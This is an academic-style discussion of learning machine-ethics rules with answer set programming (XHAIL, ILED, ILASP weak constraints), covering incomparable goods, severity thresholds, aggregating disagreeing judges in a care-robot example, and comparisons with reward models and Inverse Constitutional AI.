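Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini and Francesca Lisi have used ASP to represent ethical rules and inductive logic programming to learn them. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, start from the problem that company codes of ethics use words such as "honesty" without saying how to apply them. They gave a learner called XHAIL five answers by customer service staff, three of them labelled unethical. One of the three promoted a product as environmentally friendly when this was irrelevant to the customer's question. XHAIL learned, with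 slightly simplified names:

```
unethical(V) :- sensitive_slogan(V), not_relevant(V), answer(V).
```

A later system revises its rule as new cases arrive. In *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents*, Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2020) used a learner called ILED on health claims about products. From one unethical answer, ILED learned a rule that classed every answer as unethical. After an acceptable answer with a scientific certificate, it limited the rule to answers without one. Another acceptable answer had no certificate but made no health claim, so the final rule classes only health claims without a certificate as unethical.

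Neither system used ILASP. That paper and *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) mention it only as a tool for future work. The examples are single actions labelled unethical or not, so none are ordering examples, and neither system uses weak constraints.

Such labels leave out how urgently a person needs something. In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (2022), by Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, a resident called Carla asks the robot to take insulin from another resident, Dave. From labelled cases, XHAIL learns that taking someone's insulin is unethical unless the robot knows that the person is not diabetic. This is a sensible default, and negation as failure expresses it well, but the rule is the same whether Carla wants a spare dose or will die without one.

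A hard constraint that forbids every unethical action would make this problem worse. If leaving Carla without insulin were also unethical, no action would be allowed and the program would have no answer set. Weak constraints could rank two bad options, and learning them would require comparisons such as "taking Dave's spare insulin is better than letting Carla die". Dyoub and colleagues plan to learn the preferences of individual patients and check whether they are ethical before the robot acts on them. ILASP could learn both the ethical limits, as hard constraints, and the preferences within those limits, as weak constraints.

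### Choosing the moral vocabulary

ILASP can learn that breaking a promise is worse than causing a delay only if someone has recorded promises and delays as facts. Choosing those facts already involves moral judgment. One person may describe an act as `lied(a)` and another as `protected_secret(a)`, and a theory that penalises lies will treat the two descriptions differently. Numerical scores raise a similar problem. Dyoub and colleagues (2019) doubt that anyone can grade duties on a scale from −2 to 2, as GenEth and its predecessors do.

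In GenEth, the vocabulary starts empty, and the ethicist adds features as cases require them. The first two cases in the driving example needed only three duties. The drive to the hospital required adding the speed limit and harm to people, and the hay bale required a wider range of scores. An ILASP user could work the same way, adding a predicate whenever the judgments that a theory misses have something in common.

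Language models could do some of this work. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM2LAS, a system that turns short stories into learning tasks for ILASP. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, translates each sentence into a fact, so "Sam moved to the bathroom" becomes `go_to(sam,bathroom)`. It also generates the material for the mode declarations. An ASP solver then tries to answer a question about the story. If the answer is wrong, ILASP receives the correct one and learns a rule, for example that people who pick up an object carry it until they drop it.

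LLM2LAS learns ordinary rules and has no ordering examples. Adding them would be fairly simple, because the language model could translate the two situations separately and the person's verdict would supply the comparison. Translating moral descriptions accurately would be harder, because whether someone "abandoned" a friend or "gave her space" depends on much more than the verb. The stories LLM2LAS translates come from a benchmark with a small vocabulary, about people moving around and picking things up.

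Stronger models will make fewer mistakes, and people can correct the facts before ILASP uses them. Random mistakes would do limited damage, since ILASP tolerated many random errors in the journey experiment. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If a model always recorded harm to strangers but overlooked harm to relatives, ILASP could learn a priority that nobody holds, and the theory might still reproduce every judgment. Checking the facts before seeing any verdicts would help keep people from adjusting a description to justify a conclusion.

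### Goods that people can't rank

Some philosophers think there are several basic goods, such as honesty and kindness, and that no common scale always ranks them. Weak constraints rank every pair of situations, so they can't represent this view directly.

Suppose someone can't decide whether to tell a dying friend a painful truth bluntly or stay silent. Telling it gently would be better than telling it bluntly, so if bluntness and silence were equally good, telling it gently would also be better than silence. Many people still couldn't rank the gentle truth against silence, which suggests that the original options were not equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Entering the undecided pair in ILASP as `=` would force the conclusion that telling the truth gently is better than silence, which the person rejects.

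Leaving the pair out avoids that conclusion, but the learned theory will rank the two options anyway. A better solution is to keep more than one theory and count one option as better only if all the theories agree. For the dying friend, one theory could put honesty first and the other could put avoiding distress first:

| Option | Dishonesty | Distress | Honesty first | Distress first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
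| Gentle truth | 0 | 2 | 1st | 2nd |
| Blunt truth | 0 | 3 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Silence | 1 | 0 | 3rd | 1st |

Both theories rank the gentle truth above the blunt one, but they differ on how silence compares with each, so silence remains unranked against either. With enough complete rankings, this method can represent any transitive ordering that has unranked pairs, but finding the other theories takes extra work.

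A machine may still have to act when the theories conflict. Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Under the same policy, the machine here could refer unranked choices to a person when there is time.

### Trivial gains at a high level

Strict priority is uncomfortable in ethics because a theory with preventing injury at level 2 and protecting privacy at level 1 ranks publishing a million people's medical records as better than causing one bruise. W. D. Ross, whose theory of duties influenced GenEth's predecessors, held that which duty is strongest depends on the circumstances. A serious promise may outweigh a small favour to a stranger, while saving a life outweighs a trivial promise, so no fixed ranking of "keep promises" and "help others" gives both verdicts.

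A threshold in the body of a weak constraint can separate serious injuries from minor ones. With severity S from 1 to 10:

```
:~ injury(P,S), S >= 5. [1@2, P]
:~ injury(P,S), S < 5.  [S@1, P, injury]
:~ exposed(P).          [2@1, P, exposed]
```

Serious injuries take priority. A bruise of severity 1 now has a penalty of 1 at the lower level, and exposing one person's medical records has a penalty of 2 at the same level, so exposing a million records counts for far more than a bruise.

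Thresholds also address an objection to fixed weights. Anderson and Anderson report an earlier proof that a simple weighted sum can't capture how duties interact, which is one reason they chose inductive logic programming. Conditions in a constraint's body solve some cases, because they let a duty's importance depend on how badly an action violates it or on what else is true. Ranked levels aren't enough by themselves, because a large enough weight can produce the same ordering when scores have a limited range.

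But the threshold only moves the problem, because a single injury of severity 5 now outranks any number of injuries of severity 4. Putting every injury on one level would remove this jump, but enough bruises would then outweigh a death. If each injury adds a fixed penalty for its severity, either injuries above some severity outrank any number of milder ones, or enough of the mildest injuries outweigh the worst one.

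Some people reject both. They judge that, at every step down the scale, a very large number of slightly milder injuries is worse than one more severe injury, but that no number of bruises is worse than a death. These judgments form a cycle, so no set of weak constraints can reproduce all of them.

As with the journeys, the mode declarations can favour strict priority before anyone gives a judgment. For moral judgments, the user should also allow trade-offs and ask about cases with extreme numbers.

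### When people disagree

Combining several people's judgments can create a contradiction even if every person is consistent. Suppose a care robot's patient refuses to take medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, keep reminding the patient or tell the doctor. Accepting the refusal means that nobody follows up, reminders pester the patient, and telling the doctor breaks a confidence. Three people have these priorities:

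| Person | Worst fault (level 2) | Next worst (level 1) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Breaking a confidence | Pestering | Accept, remind, tell |
| Ben | No follow-up | Breaking a confidence | Remind, tell, accept |
| Chloe | Pestering | No follow-up | Tell, accept, remind |

Ana and Chloe prefer accepting to reminding. Ana and Ben prefer reminding to telling. Ben and Chloe prefer telling to accepting. Each majority is two to one, and the three majorities form a cycle.

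The three people make nine judgments in total, and ILASP finds no solution if it has to reproduce all of them. If each judgment has an example penalty of p, the best possible ranking reproduces five and misses four. Ana's theory does this with two conditions, for a score of 2 + 4p, and so do Ben's and Chloe's. ILASP therefore returns a theory that ranks the options exactly as one of the three people does and contradicts each of the others on two of the three pairs. Because the three theories tie, the judgments don't determine whose ranking it returns.

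A user couldn't tell from the pooled theory alone that it contradicts anyone's judgments. The list of missed judgments would show this if the user names each judgment after the person who made it, as in `ben2`. If every judgment carries the same penalty, people who judge more pairs also have more influence. If Ana compares 45 pairs and Ben compares nine, a penalty of 1 for each of her judgments and 5 for each of his gives them the same total penalty.

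Learning a separate theory for each person keeps their disagreements visible. Ana and Ben both object to breaking a confidence, but Ben thinks it is worse if nobody follows up. They could discuss that priority directly, or find out that they are imagining different patients. Anderson and Anderson see this as a general benefit of explicit principles, which show whether people disagree about which features matter, how strongly those features are present, or how much weight they should have.

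Separate theories don't determine what a shared robot should do. People could use each theory as a vote on the case at hand. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018) combines machine learning with voting theory to learn a model of a society's preferences. Any voting rule must still break cycles, but people can choose the rule openly instead of leaving the result to ILASP's search.

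Choices that mainly affect one person may not require combining theories. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* that designers can't build in all ethical principles once and for all. They think digital systems also need people's own "soft" ethical preferences, in a usable format and linked to the individual. A short list of weak constraints could be one such format. If the patient in the example has firm views about confidentiality, these may matter more than what Ana, Ben and Chloe would choose.

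### Reward models and principles in plain language

Developers of language models already use pairwise judgments on a large scale. People compare two answers to the same request, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give the better answer a higher score. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

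where r is the score. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible.

A reward model works directly on text, so nobody has to choose predicates, and it can learn from far more judgments than ILASP can handle. But it gives each option one score, so, like ILASP's weak constraints, it can't represent incomparability or a cycle. For the nine judgments by Ana, Ben and Chloe, ILASP would learn one person's ranking. The best-fitting reward model would give all three options the same score, even though nobody considers them equal.

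Another approach, Inverse Constitutional AI (2024), uses a language model to put the priorities into words. The model reads pairs of answers and proposes principles that might explain people's choices, such as "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty". The method merges similar principles and keeps those that best predict the judgments. To test the resulting list, the researchers have a language model use it to judge the same pairs, then count how often its verdicts match the original ones.

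| | ILASP | Reward model | Extracted principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Facts in a chosen vocabulary | Text | Text |
| Result | Ranked weak constraints | Parameters of a neural network | A list of sentences |
| When priorities conflict | Levels and weights decide | The network's scores decide | A language model decides |
| What people can check | The priorities and the exact reason for each verdict | Scores for particular answers | The wording, and verdicts on particular pairs |

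Extracted principles are the easiest to read, but their effect is less certain than their wording suggests. "Be honest" and "be kind" may both be on the list, with nothing to establish which prevails when they conflict. The outcome then depends on the language model that applies them, and could change with a different model. With weak constraints, anyone can calculate the verdict by hand and find the priority level that produced it. But someone still has to decide the facts, such as whether a misleading silence counts as deception when the theory penalises `deceived(P)`.

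No study seems to compare the three methods' accuracy on the same moral judgments. Reward models probably do better with many thousands of comparisons of long texts, because they can use details that no list of predicates would include. ILASP is better suited to a few dozen judgments from one person about options with a handful of features. The recipe study's 48 features led to running times of many hours, and a moral dilemma in ordinary prose might need far more features.

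The methods could also be combined. A language model could propose principles and rate each option on them, and ILASP could then learn from people's comparisons which principles take priority. For the care robot, the ratings might record how far each option breaks a confidence or pesters the patient. People could dispute a rating without revisiting the priorities. They would have to check a good sample of the ratings themselves, though, because a model that consistently underrated broken confidences would distort every theory ILASP learned from its ratings.
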